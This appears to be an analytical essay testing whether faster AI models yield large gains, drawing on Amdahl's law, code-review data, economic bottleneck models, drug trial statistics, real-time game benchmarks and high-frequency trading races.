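In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI affects an economy only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change the way they work. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories and reorganised the work. On this view, a hospital or bank with a faster model must still work within the same procedures, contracts and legal duties.

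Software developers use AI widely, but that does not necessarily mean human review and slow tools no longer limit the gain from faster AI. He et al. cite a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day, and a 2025 Google report of 90% adoption. Some companies have made AI use compulsory. Shopify told employees that it expected them to use AI effectively, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

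However, developers at the firm in the study did not get the full benefit of AI as soon as they started using it. Output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimated increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from no effect. Replacing old code takes a company much longer than buying a faster model.

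That seems to me too strong as support for premise 3, though.

Nine months is a long delay compared with a model's response time, but the firm did adapt. A later upgrade may produce gains sooner if people already know how to use the tools.

### Sampling, automating or dropping review

A team can spend less time on review if it accepts more errors. Suppose 5 in 100 of the assistant's changes contain a serious fault, and the programmer catches 60% of the faults in the changes they review. If they review every change, two faults per 100 changes get through. If they review one change in three, four get through, but the average review time falls from 15 minutes to 5. With the faster model and tools, the job then takes 16 minutes on average and the total speed-up reaches 6.25.

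Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a fault does. Reviewing 100 changes takes 1,500 minutes and catches three faults, or 500 minutes per fault. Review is worth the time if a missed fault does more harm than losing about eight hours of work. That is probably the case for a payment system but not for a script that one person uses once. If a better model makes serious faults in only 1% of its changes, each fault caught takes 2,500 minutes of review, so the team can reasonably review less.

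Many developers already skip review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations and found a smaller change. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The typical rate for AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who direct many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% before agents were in use to below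 30%, so AI can't explain all of their lack of review.

Automation can also remove a human step completely. Dally told the GTC audience that whenever Nvidia moved to a new chip-making process, eight people used to spend about ten months adapting a library of up to 3,000 standard circuit components. A program now does this, and he says its results are better than the human designs. Such work suits automation because a computer can check whether a circuit meets its specification.

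Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that most work will keep needing human effort in proportion to its size. In this model, a fixed share of the decisions in a job are novel, meaning that the agent can't guess what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions and spend some time checking and correcting the rest, so a job twice as large needs twice as much human effort. A better agent reduces the effort per decision but doesn't change this proportion unless it can do the whole job alone. Automated tests help with checking, but they can't test for something the customer wants but hasn't expressed.

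Liang acknowledges that the proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the simulations use invented parameters rather than data. In the simulations, a better agent still saves considerable human effort. When 30% of decisions are novel, an agent that is more accurate and corrects most of its own mistakes reduces human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36.

The savings on checking can be even larger. Suppose each step of a job succeeds independently with probability p, and the programmer wants at least an 80% chance that every step since the last check is correct. The checks can then be (log 0.8)/(log p) steps apart, rounded down.

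| Success rate per step | Steps between checks | Checks in a 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 500 |
| 99% | 22 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 4 |

Liang uses this formula to argue that checking stays proportional to the length of the job, which is correct for any fixed success rate. But the table shows that cutting the error rate to a tenth cuts the number of checks to about a tenth. Extra compute can't make the programmer read faster, but it can leave the programmer with much less to read if it makes the assistant more reliable. In that case, premise 3 fails because premise 4 does.

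### Doing more work in the same time

In 1988 John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, objected to how people used Amdahl's law. His group had run scientific programs more than 1,000 times faster on a machine with 1,024 processors, a far greater speedup than sceptics had thought possible. He pointed out that scientists with a faster computer usually run a larger problem, such as a finer simulation, in about the same time, rather than the same problem in less time. The parts that can't run in parallel often hardly grow as the problem gets larger.

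Apply this to the coding job. Keep it at 100 minutes, with 40 for tools and review, and let a tenfold faster model work for the full 60. The model now does what used to take 600 minutes, so the whole job would have taken 640 minutes at the old speed. The gain is 6.4 times instead of 2.17. In general it is

(1 − f) + fs,

which has no upper limit as s grows.

This only works if the other steps don't grow with the model's work. If the assistant uses the extra time to reason longer about one change, the programmer still has only one change to read. If it instead writes ten times as many changes, and each needs its own tests and review, testing and review grow from 40 minutes to 400. Ten changes then take 460 minutes instead of 1,000, and the gain is again 2.17. The firm that He and colleagues studied mostly produced more changes, though the changes were also larger, which is why its reviewers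 had twice as much to do.

Gustafson's formula also counts all the extra work as valuable, but if the assistant had already found the right fix after six minutes, the other 54 minutes of work would add nothing.

### How much of the work has to stay human

Using Amdahl's law to calculate a limit from how much of a job people do today assumes that their part can't get any faster. Sinsky and colleagues (2016), for example, timed 57 American doctors and found that they spent 27% of the working day face to face with patients. On that assumption, even if everything else took no time, a doctor could do at most 1/0.27, or about 3.7 times, as much.

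But a record of how people spend their time doesn't show how much time the job requires. Some of those conversations could be shorter without harming the patient, and others are probably too short already. Even a legal requirement may take little time to meet. If the law requires a doctor to sign the report on a scan, signing takes seconds, and how long the doctor should study the scan first is a separate question.

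The calculated limit is also very sensitive to the human share of total time. A 20% share limits the gain to 5 times, a 10% share to 10 times and a 5% share to 20 times. When the share is small, an error of a few percentage points in estimating it can double or halve the calculated limit.

Human review of code shows how quickly such a share can change. People at the firm looked at nearly nine in ten pull requests in early 2024, but only about two in three by early 2026. We don't know whether that is more than necessary or too little, because the harm from a poorly understood codebase may take years to appear. A company could find out by randomly assigning changes to a full human review, a quick look or no review, then tracking faults and repair time over several years. The study by He and colleagues had no such experiment to draw on, since the firm decided for itself which changes could skip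 human review.

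## How experiments and other unautomated steps limit research and growth

Premise 3, that AI can't shorten or remove the slow steps, is most likely to hold in laboratories and hospitals. A software firm can decide to review less of its code, but a biologist who wants to know how mice fare after a year on a new drug has to wait a year.

### Amodei's five limits

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Dario Amodei, 2024) describes a hypothetical data centre running millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei has a commercial interest in the answer as chief executive of Anthropic, but he rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world within days. He also rejected the opposite view, close to Kelly's in *Thinkism*, that real-world data and social factors already limit the rate of progress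 and better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

He borrowed a tool from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, so the marginal return to pilots is low. In the same way, Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence": how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He listed five things that can keep those returns low:

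- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. A far better mind could forecast the paths of three bodies orbiting each other only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
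- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials, and they change their habits slowly.
- Physical laws set limits on, for example, how densely engineers can pack transistors on a chip.

Amodei expects these limits to constrain progress heavily at first, but he thinks most will weaken as researchers increasingly use intelligence to work around them. With enough intelligence available, researchers might build a bigger particle accelerator, learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or improve how clinical trials work. He considers only the physical laws absolute.

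Amodei's best evidence comes from the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei attributes most of that delay to the time it took someone to make the connection, not to slow experiments. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

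That is a fair reply to Kelly, although it's easier to spot a neglected idea after somebody has made it work. We can't tell how many ideas looked just as promising in the 1980s and led nowhere, and testing those takes laboratory time too. Others think Amodei concedes too much. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asked how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

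### A model of research with bottlenecks

Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones turned Amodei's question into a formula in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). Jones treats research as a collection of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, including microscopes as well as AI, can do a share γ. M measures how productive the machines are at their tasks, and θ measures how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

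θ determines which kind of average turns the output of separate tasks into progress. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and a machine raises one of them to a million. The ordinary average (θ = 1) rises to about 500,000. The harmonic mean (θ = −1) rises only to 2. In the strictest case, as θ goes to minus infinity, progress equals the smaller output and stays at 1. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so that no amount of success at some tasks can make up for a complete failure at the others.

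A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between tasks to make progress as fast as it can. Let C be the number of times more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person, at the tasks machines do. C rises in proportion to M if prices stay the same. It follows from Jones's Proposition 1 that progress, relative to a laboratory with the same budget in which people do everything, is

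P = [γC^(−b) + (1 − γ)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

For negative θ, b lies between 0 and 1. As M grows without limit, so does C, and the term γC^(−b) shrinks to zero. Since 1/b = 1 − 1/θ, what remains is

P = (1 − γ)^(−(1 − 1/θ)).

If half the tasks are automated, infinitely productive machines can therefore speed up progress by at most 4 times at θ = −1 and 2 times in the strictest case. If nine tenths are automated, the limits are 100 times and 10 times.

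The factor of 4 comes from two doublings. Once machine tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can move its whole budget to the human half of the work, which doubles the output of every human task. Progress then doubles again because the automated half no longer lowers the harmonic mean. In the strictest case, only the first doubling occurs, and the result matches Amdahl's limit of 1/(1 − γ). Jones links Amdahl's law to θ = −1, which is also correct if the laboratory can't move resources between tasks.

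The table shows what happens on the way to the limit, with θ = −1.

| Cost advantage of machines (C) | Machine share of spending, half automated | Progress, half automated | Progress, nine tenths automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 33% | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 9% | 3.3 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.9 | 84 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 4 | 100 |

Jones also finds that, in the short run, a 1% rise in M speeds up progress by 1% times the machine share of spending, which is why the spending column matters. At a share of 33%, progress speeds up by a third of 1%. As machines improve, their tasks get cheaper and take up less of the budget, so the next 1% rise in M adds less. By the time C reaches 10,000, it adds only a hundredth of 1%.

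The row for C = 4 roughly matches Jones's starting point, in which machines do half the tasks and receive a third of research spending. A laboratory could then make its machines 25 times more productive at the tasks they already do, or it could use the same machines, without improving them, for nine tenths of all tasks. Either change raises progress to 3.3. After that, improving the machines that do the original half can add at most another fifth, while the laboratory that automated more tasks can still make most of its gains. Automating more tasks can therefore matter more than speeding up those already automated, provided the machines have a real cost advantage; at C = 1 they have none, and automating more tasks doesn't raise progress.

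A faster model raises M, and a more capable one may also raise γ. Premise 4 effectively means that extra compute can raise only M.

Starting from today's mix of people and machines, Jones calculates that infinitely productive machines would speed up research 2.25 times if they took over no new tasks. The speedup would be only 1.44 times if AI does half of what machines do now and other machines, such as telescopes and centrifuges, don't improve. If infinitely good AI also took over 90% of the tasks people do now, the limit would be 225 times, compared with 4 times if it took over 25%. However capable AI is, it would have to take over about half of today's human tasks to speed up research tenfold.

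All of these numbers depend heavily on θ. Jones takes the value of −1 from a study that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found −1 for the median field. That study compared teams made up of different people. It shows how far a strong researcher can make up for a weak one, and nobody has established that AI and a laboratory combine in the same way. Jones also appeals to experience. His computer takes a minute over a calculation that would occupy him for a lifetime by hand, and economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. (Economists did use the speed to attempt analyses that nobody would have started by hand.)

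The model also measures progress per dollar rather than per year. A laboratory that saves money on automated tasks can run more experiments at once, but each one takes as long as before. The acceleration applies only to the first moment after AI improves. If discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, as Jones thinks they do for economic growth and computer chips, later gains will be smaller.

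### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied similar reasoning to the whole American economy. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another, at 0.3. This corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, a tighter bottleneck than in the median research field.

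The researchers first examined past automation. In their model, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the machine becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at that moment, so switching brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. To measure automation, the researchers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken them over. By this count, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Combining these results with official productivity data, they estimated that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

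They then asked what would have happened if firms had automated nothing new after 1950 while the existing machines went on improving at the same rate. Productivity, meaning output beyond what more labour and capital explain, would have grown at least 87% less since then. Better machines at the old tasks would have added little because the tasks still left to people would have limited output, as in Benjamin Jones's table but across a whole economy.

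The 87% estimate is uncertain. It falls to 57% at an elasticity of 0.1. If ChatGPT overestimated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the researchers don't report how much growth would be lost in that case. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

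For the future, the model also includes the production of new ideas. Automation produces more ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation, so growth accelerates. In one run of the model, machines improve as fast as they have across private business, and in the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
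|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is a sign that the model leaves out limits such as land and energy. The slow scenario is more surprising because growth accelerates for decades, yet people in 2060 are only 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. Whether AI will eventually automate every task hardly matters for the next 75 years, since that point is still too far away.

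These figures come from the March 2026 draft and have changed from version to version. The January draft had incomes 19% above trend by 2060. Charles Jones's slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), showed slightly larger gains than the March paper in the slow scenario and growth of 13% in the fast one. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the same growth rate for 2040.

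The history of computers is the most direct evidence on whether more computing power keeps improving outcomes. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), pointed out that people now have on their desks roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of all income in American private business peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, because prices dropped faster than use grew. We would expect this if computing and other tasks can't easily replace each other. At a share of 3%, doubling the productivity of every computer would add at most about 2% to output if computers kept doing the same tasks.

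But the tasks AI does may change. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity no longer matters once the weak links aren't human labour, and expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. He also expects growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, with energy a more likely bottleneck than people. This is a sound objection to the model, whose slow scenario assumes that automation continues much as it has since 1950. The evidence for the 2030 date is weaker, because it extends a trend in computer-based tasks to physical ones, and a robot that can rewire an old house has to cope with much that no benchmark measures. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Economists on both sides can accept that weak links matter and still disagree about how quickly AI will remove them.

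### Developing a new drug

Both models take the list of tasks as given and describe who does them and how productively. In many kinds of research, though, and most clearly in drug development, much of the time is spent repeating a slow step because the previous attempt failed.

In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage of drug development takes and how many candidates survive it. During discovery, researchers search for a molecule that acts on the chosen target in the body, then improve it. Phase I of the human trials mainly tests safety, Phase II tests whether the drug works in a limited number of patients, and Phase III tests whether that result holds in many more.

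| Stage | Years | Candidates that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal testing | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% |
| Submission and approval | 1.5 | 91% |

A drug that passes every stage takes 13.5 years to develop. If AI made discovery instant, development would still take 9 years, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Human trials and the approval process take up 8 of those 9 years. So far, this example illustrates premises 2 and 3.

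Most candidates don't pass every stage, however. Multiplying the last four success rates shows that only 11.7% of the candidates that enter Phase I reach the market, so companies have to test between eight and nine for each new drug. On average, a candidate entering Phase I spends

1.5 + 0.54 × 2.5 + 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.13 × 1.5 ≈ 3.5 years

in trials and approval before it fails or succeeds, if we count each stage at full length. Dividing by 11.7% gives about 30 years of trials and approval for each new drug, most of them spent on candidates that fail.

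Now suppose that discovery takes as long as ever, but AI improves predictions of which drugs will work, doubling the Phase II success rate to 68%. Companies then need only about four candidates for each new drug.

| | Years from start to approval for one successful drug | Years of trials and approval per new drug |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated in 2010 | 13.5 | 30 |
| Instant discovery | 9 | 30 |
| Phase II success doubled | 13.5 | 18 |
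| Both | 9 | 18 |

Instant discovery brings a particular drug to patients sooner, but it doesn't help companies get more drugs out of the trials they can run. Better predictions let the same hospitals and volunteers produce 1.7 times as many new drugs, although each trial takes just as long. Premise 3 is therefore right about how long a trial takes and wrong about how many trials each new drug needs. Doubling Phase II success would also save more money than free discovery. Based on the same paper's estimates of what each stage costs, it would reduce spending per new drug from about $870 million to about $580 million, compared with $650 million for free discovery.

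It is still uncertain whether AI can predict that well. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in Phase I, far more than the 54% in the table. In Phase II the rate was about 40%, close to the usual figure. With rates of 85% and 40%, each new drug needs about 22 years of trials and approval instead of 30. But the Phase II figure is based on only ten molecules, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The pattern would make sense if AI has become good at designing molecules that people tolerate but no better at picking the right target. Doubling the Phase II rate would mostly require picking better targets.

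One of the more advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule, and reported going from target to a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months, well under half the usual time for discovery. Xu and colleagues (2025) then gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with the placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so larger trials will have to confirm the effect, and AI does not make those trials any faster.

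Even if every candidate succeeded, each new drug would still need eight years of trials and approval unless researchers could shorten the trials. The number of patients needed to detect a drug's effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. This can save years of recruitment, though doctors still have to wait to see how the patients do. Amodei suggests that better science could also make human trials less necessary or cheaper. Regulators would first have to accept any substitute for a trial, and researchers would need to compare it with trials of the usual length to show that it predicts what happens in patients.

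## Where being faster keeps paying

In most of the examples so far, the task stays the same while the system works on it. A bug in a program, for example, will still be there in an hour. Premise 1, that every task has a speed beyond which more speed adds almost nothing, is harder to defend when the situation changes. If the change comes from the environment, such as a bend in the road, a system that is fast enough to respond doesn't need more speed. A rival, however, can get faster too, so a system that was fast enough to win last year may lose this year.

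### Games that keep running

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested the first case with RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of video game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The model reads a text description of the game and chooses from a list of legal actions. While it computes, the game continues with the previous command. In Snake, the snake moves 1.5 times a second. In one game, a model chose a left turn that was safe when it read the board, but it took 824 milliseconds to answer. By then the snake had moved down a square, and the turn killed it.

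Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake. The researchers compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with the decision model Jev, which took about half a second. Both played the same test tasks at several game speeds, and also with the game paused during each response. The table shows average scores across the six games.

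| | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Game at double speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Game at 1.5 times normal speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Game at normal speed | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Game paused during each response | 43.9 | 28.3 |

A paused game shows how a model would do if it made the same decisions with no delay, so the last row shows the most that speed alone can achieve. Faster responses could gain Jev at most about 15 points and GPT-6.1-sol at most about 42. GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six games when they were paused but lost all six when they were running.

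Halving the speed of the game has much the same effect for the player as doubling the speed of the model. Jev's score therefore roughly doubles when its relative speed doubles. GPT-6.1-sol's score doesn't change, because its commands arrive so late that a little less delay makes no difference. Somebody who tested only the first three rows might wrongly conclude that speed doesn't matter for this model, and would miss a 42-point difference.

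Jev was already fast enough for one game, Bird, in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes, but it still played badly. It scored 7.1 points with the game running and 6.9 with it paused. Pan and colleagues suggest that delay did so little harm because each response sets a whole schedule of flaps, which the game keeps executing until the next response.

StartLux 27B, a decision model that took 0.82 seconds per response, had the highest average score of any tested model with the games running, at 16.6. StartLux 4B, a smaller model from the same family, took 0.28 seconds and averaged 12.2. Which of the two did better depended on the game. In Snake, the larger model typically needed 0.86 seconds, longer than the snake takes to move, so it scored only 2.4 against the smaller model's 21.5. In Tetris, a piece falls through many rows before it lands, so the larger model had time to respond,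 and its better decisions earned it 33.1 against 7.9.

These results come from only ten test tasks per game. The models also read text descriptions instead of interpreting images, which would take time and introduce errors, so a system with a camera would probably do worse.

### A slow model that teaches a fast one

Pan and colleagues then found a way to use GPT-6.1-sol's better decisions without waiting for them. Jev first played practice tasks at normal speed. GPT-6.1-sol studied the failures, went back to saved points in those games, and tried other actions with the clock paused or slowed. It then wrote short instructions for Jev, such as releasing Mario's jump button before jumping again, or keeping an escape route open in Snake. Jev tested drafts of these instructions at normal speed. The researchers adopted new instructions for a game only if the instructions raised Jev's score on a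 separate set of tasks, and measured the final result on a third set.

After two rounds, Jev's average had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games. Its responses were no faster in principle, and GPT-6.1-sol did not play. The 10.7-point gain is nearly three quarters of the gain Jev would have made by responding instantly with its old instructions. Calls to both models during the improvement process cost about $24 in total.

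Practice seems to have mattered more than written instructions. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions from the records of failed games alone, Jev scored 13.1, slightly worse than before. After one round with both kinds of practice, it scored 19.4. The researchers didn't give each version the same amount of practice, though, so part of the difference could come from the extra attempts.

The instructions also helped other models. StartLux 27B's score rose from 2.4 to 19.5 in Snake, the game it had seemed too slow for. The instructions cover when to turn as well as where, and a player who plans for a delay can tolerate a longer one. The speed a system needs therefore depends partly on how well it plays.

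This experiment counts against premise 4, that extra compute only makes a system faster. The researchers used a slow model between games, when nothing was moving, and play during the games improved. But the method needs an environment that can return to a saved state. A driver can't go back to the moment before a crash and try braking earlier, except in a simulator.

### Opponents who also get faster

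Kang and colleagues studied contests that favor the faster side. In HFTBench, language models trade on a simulated exchange that uses historical share prices, and those that respond sooner get better prices. In StreetFighter, two models control the characters in a fighting game.

Kang and colleagues gave up some quality for speed by storing a model's numbers less precisely. Storing each number in eight bits barely reduced quality. Using four bits makes the arithmetic faster but can ruin the answers, so the researchers used four bits only in some layers, starting with those where it reduced quality least. The trading results in the table are for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), and the fighting results are for one with 3 billion.

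| Share of layers at four bits | Trading: response time | Trading: daily return | Fighting: response time | Fighting: matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | – | – | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0.0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |

In both the trading test and the fighting game, the best result came at an intermediate speed, but that speed and the best model size differed between the two. In the trading test, a model with 7 billion parameters responded faster than the larger model but lost money. It lost 3.3% a day at 619 milliseconds and 12.9% at 394 milliseconds, because making bad trades faster mostly increases the rate of loss. In the fighting game, small models with good instructions could play well enough for speed to decide many matches.

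The 72.5% win rate in the first row is the clearest measure of the effect of speed alone. The faster model won 29 of 40 matches against the same model stored with 16 bits per number, which took 349 milliseconds to respond. The two versions made decisions of nearly the same quality.

The exact position of each peak is less certain. With 40 matches, the difference between 72.5% and 80% is three wins, which could easily be luck. The trading test covered two shares on one day, and returns of 26% a day suggest that the simulation was far easier to profit in than a real market. The reward for speed also came from the pricing rule the designers chose. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 evaluations of AI trading systems and found that only 47 specified how orders were carried out, so in many of the others it's hard to know what a delay would have cost.

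In the fighting game, a character takes about 200 milliseconds to complete an action, so the game can't use faster responses. Competition therefore rewards speed only up to that point.

### Races between trading firms

Stock exchanges have no comparable limit, because they handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago. A fund in New York that tracks the same index should cost more too, but for a few milliseconds somebody is still offering it at the old price. Whoever buys it first makes a nearly certain profit, and the seller takes the loss. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

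In 2010 Spread Networks completed a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13, at an estimated cost of $300 million. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Light takes about 8 milliseconds to make the same round trip, so little further improvement was possible on that route.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied how trading opportunities changed as firms got faster. Their main result, as summarized by the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, is that the typical price gap between the Chicago contract and the New York fund lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from catching one stayed the same. Competition had raised the speed needed, so a trader with a 50-millisecond response would have caught a typical gap in 2005 but missed it by a wide margin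 in 2011.

Outsiders can't normally see how often such races happen, because an exchange's public record leaves out orders that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete messages for nine weeks of 2015, including the failed attempts. They found about one race a minute for each of the 100 largest companies. The winner was most often ahead by five to ten millionths of a second. These races made up about 22% of trading in those companies' shares.

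Races were worth about £2 on average, and about a fifth of them showed a loss one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races and made 87% of the losing attempts. On balance, they took money from everyone else in the market. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage costs investors about 0.005% of what they trade, or 50 pence on £10,000. Across the world's stock markets, that adds up to around $5 billion a year.

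Language models don't compete in races this short. The best model in HFTBench took 713 milliseconds, roughly 100,000 times the usual winning margin in London. The winners use simple programs, some built directly into chips, and pay for microwave links and space next to the exchange. Most of their advantage comes from sending messages faster, and very little from doing more arithmetic.

### Why firms keep paying for speed that helps nobody else

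A small example shows why the spending continues. Suppose two equally fast firms share a prize of £100 million a year, and a faster connection costs £30 million a year. If neither firm buys it, each earns £50 million. If only one buys it, that firm wins the whole prize and keeps £70 million after paying for the connection, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, they split the prize and keep £20 million each. Each firm does better by buying, whatever the other does, so both buy and end up £30 million worse off than if neither had. The same reasoning applies when someone offers an even faster connection.

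Budish and colleagues describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma and argue that ordinary investors pay for it. Firms that offer to buy and sell at posted prices know that faster traders will sometimes trade at their old prices before they can update them, so they charge everyone slightly more to protect themselves. In return, prices become accurate a few milliseconds earlier, which is of no use to a pension fund or a company deciding whether to build a factory.

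Premise 1 is therefore nearly right about the market as a whole but wrong about the individual trading firm, which can always benefit from extra speed as long as a rival is close behind. A study that measured only what firms earn from speed would overestimate how much it benefits everyone else.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. A lead of ten millionths of a second would then matter only when news arrives in the last ten millionths of a second of an interval, or about once in 10,000 times. Traders who saw the same news would have to compete by offering better prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of immediate trades by 17%.

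The head of a lobby group for fast traders has called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. Budish helped write both studies and design the remedy. The London data cover nine weeks at one exchange, and the worldwide figure is an extrapolation. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that computerised trading as a whole has made markets cheaper to use. They object to competition over the last few millionths of a second, and on that point I find the evidence from the failed orders hard to dismiss.

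In computer security, attackers and defenders race to find flaws, but defenders also need time to repair them. Suppose an attacker and a defender each need ten days to find the same flaw in a program, and the defender needs another 20 to test and install a repair. The program is exposed from day 10 to day 30. If AI makes only the attacker's search ten times faster, the exposure grows from 20 days to 29. If it speeds up both searches equally, the exposure is 20 days again, from day 1 to day 21. Each side therefore needs the faster search to keep up with the other, but when both have it, the exposure gets shorter only if the defender also installs repairs faster. A defender can avoid the race by finding and repairing the flaw before releasing the program.

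### What speed is worth to a buyer

Most customers of AI companies aren't in a race, but some still pay more per token for a fast mode such as Anthropic's. We can estimate how much more a customer should be willing to pay from the earlier example of the programmer whose time costs $60 an hour and who can only wait while the assistant writes 20,000 tokens.

| Output speed (tokens per second) | Wait | Value of the programmer's time |
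|---|---|---|
| 54 (standard) | 370 s | $6.17 |
| 135 (2.5 times faster) | 148 s | $2.47 |
| 750 | 27 s | $0.44 |
| 10,000 | 2 s | $0.03 |

Pan and colleagues paid $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1-sol. At that price, 20,000 tokens cost 20 cents. A service 2.5 times faster saves the programmer $3.70, so it would be worth buying even at 19 times the price. Going from 750 tokens a second to 10,000 saves only another 41 cents. The first increase in speed is therefore worth a lot to the programmer and further increases very little, as expected from premise 1. If the programmer can work on something else in the meantime, even the first increase may be worth almost nothing.

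Customers who can accept a different model can get speed for much less money. In RealtimeBench, Jev cost about 1 cent per game task and GPT-6.1-sol cost 51 cents. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that the Chinese company Xiaomi promotes for its speed, answered in 1.6 seconds on average and cost 32 cents per task. It cost less per task than GPT-6.1-sol because it used fewer tokens, but its price per million tokens works out higher, at about $3.90 against $2.20. Because these are different companies' products, the comparison gives only a rough idea of the premium for speed.

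Computer Weekly also reports that Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, hopes to reach 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second. At the fastest settings, most of the delay comes from moving data between chips. Nvidia is therefore experimenting with simpler routers that pass data on in less than 50 billionths of a second but carry only 200 gigabits a second instead of 400. This trade-off probably helps explain why fast modes cost more, since hardware that serves one customer very quickly may serve fewer customers in total.

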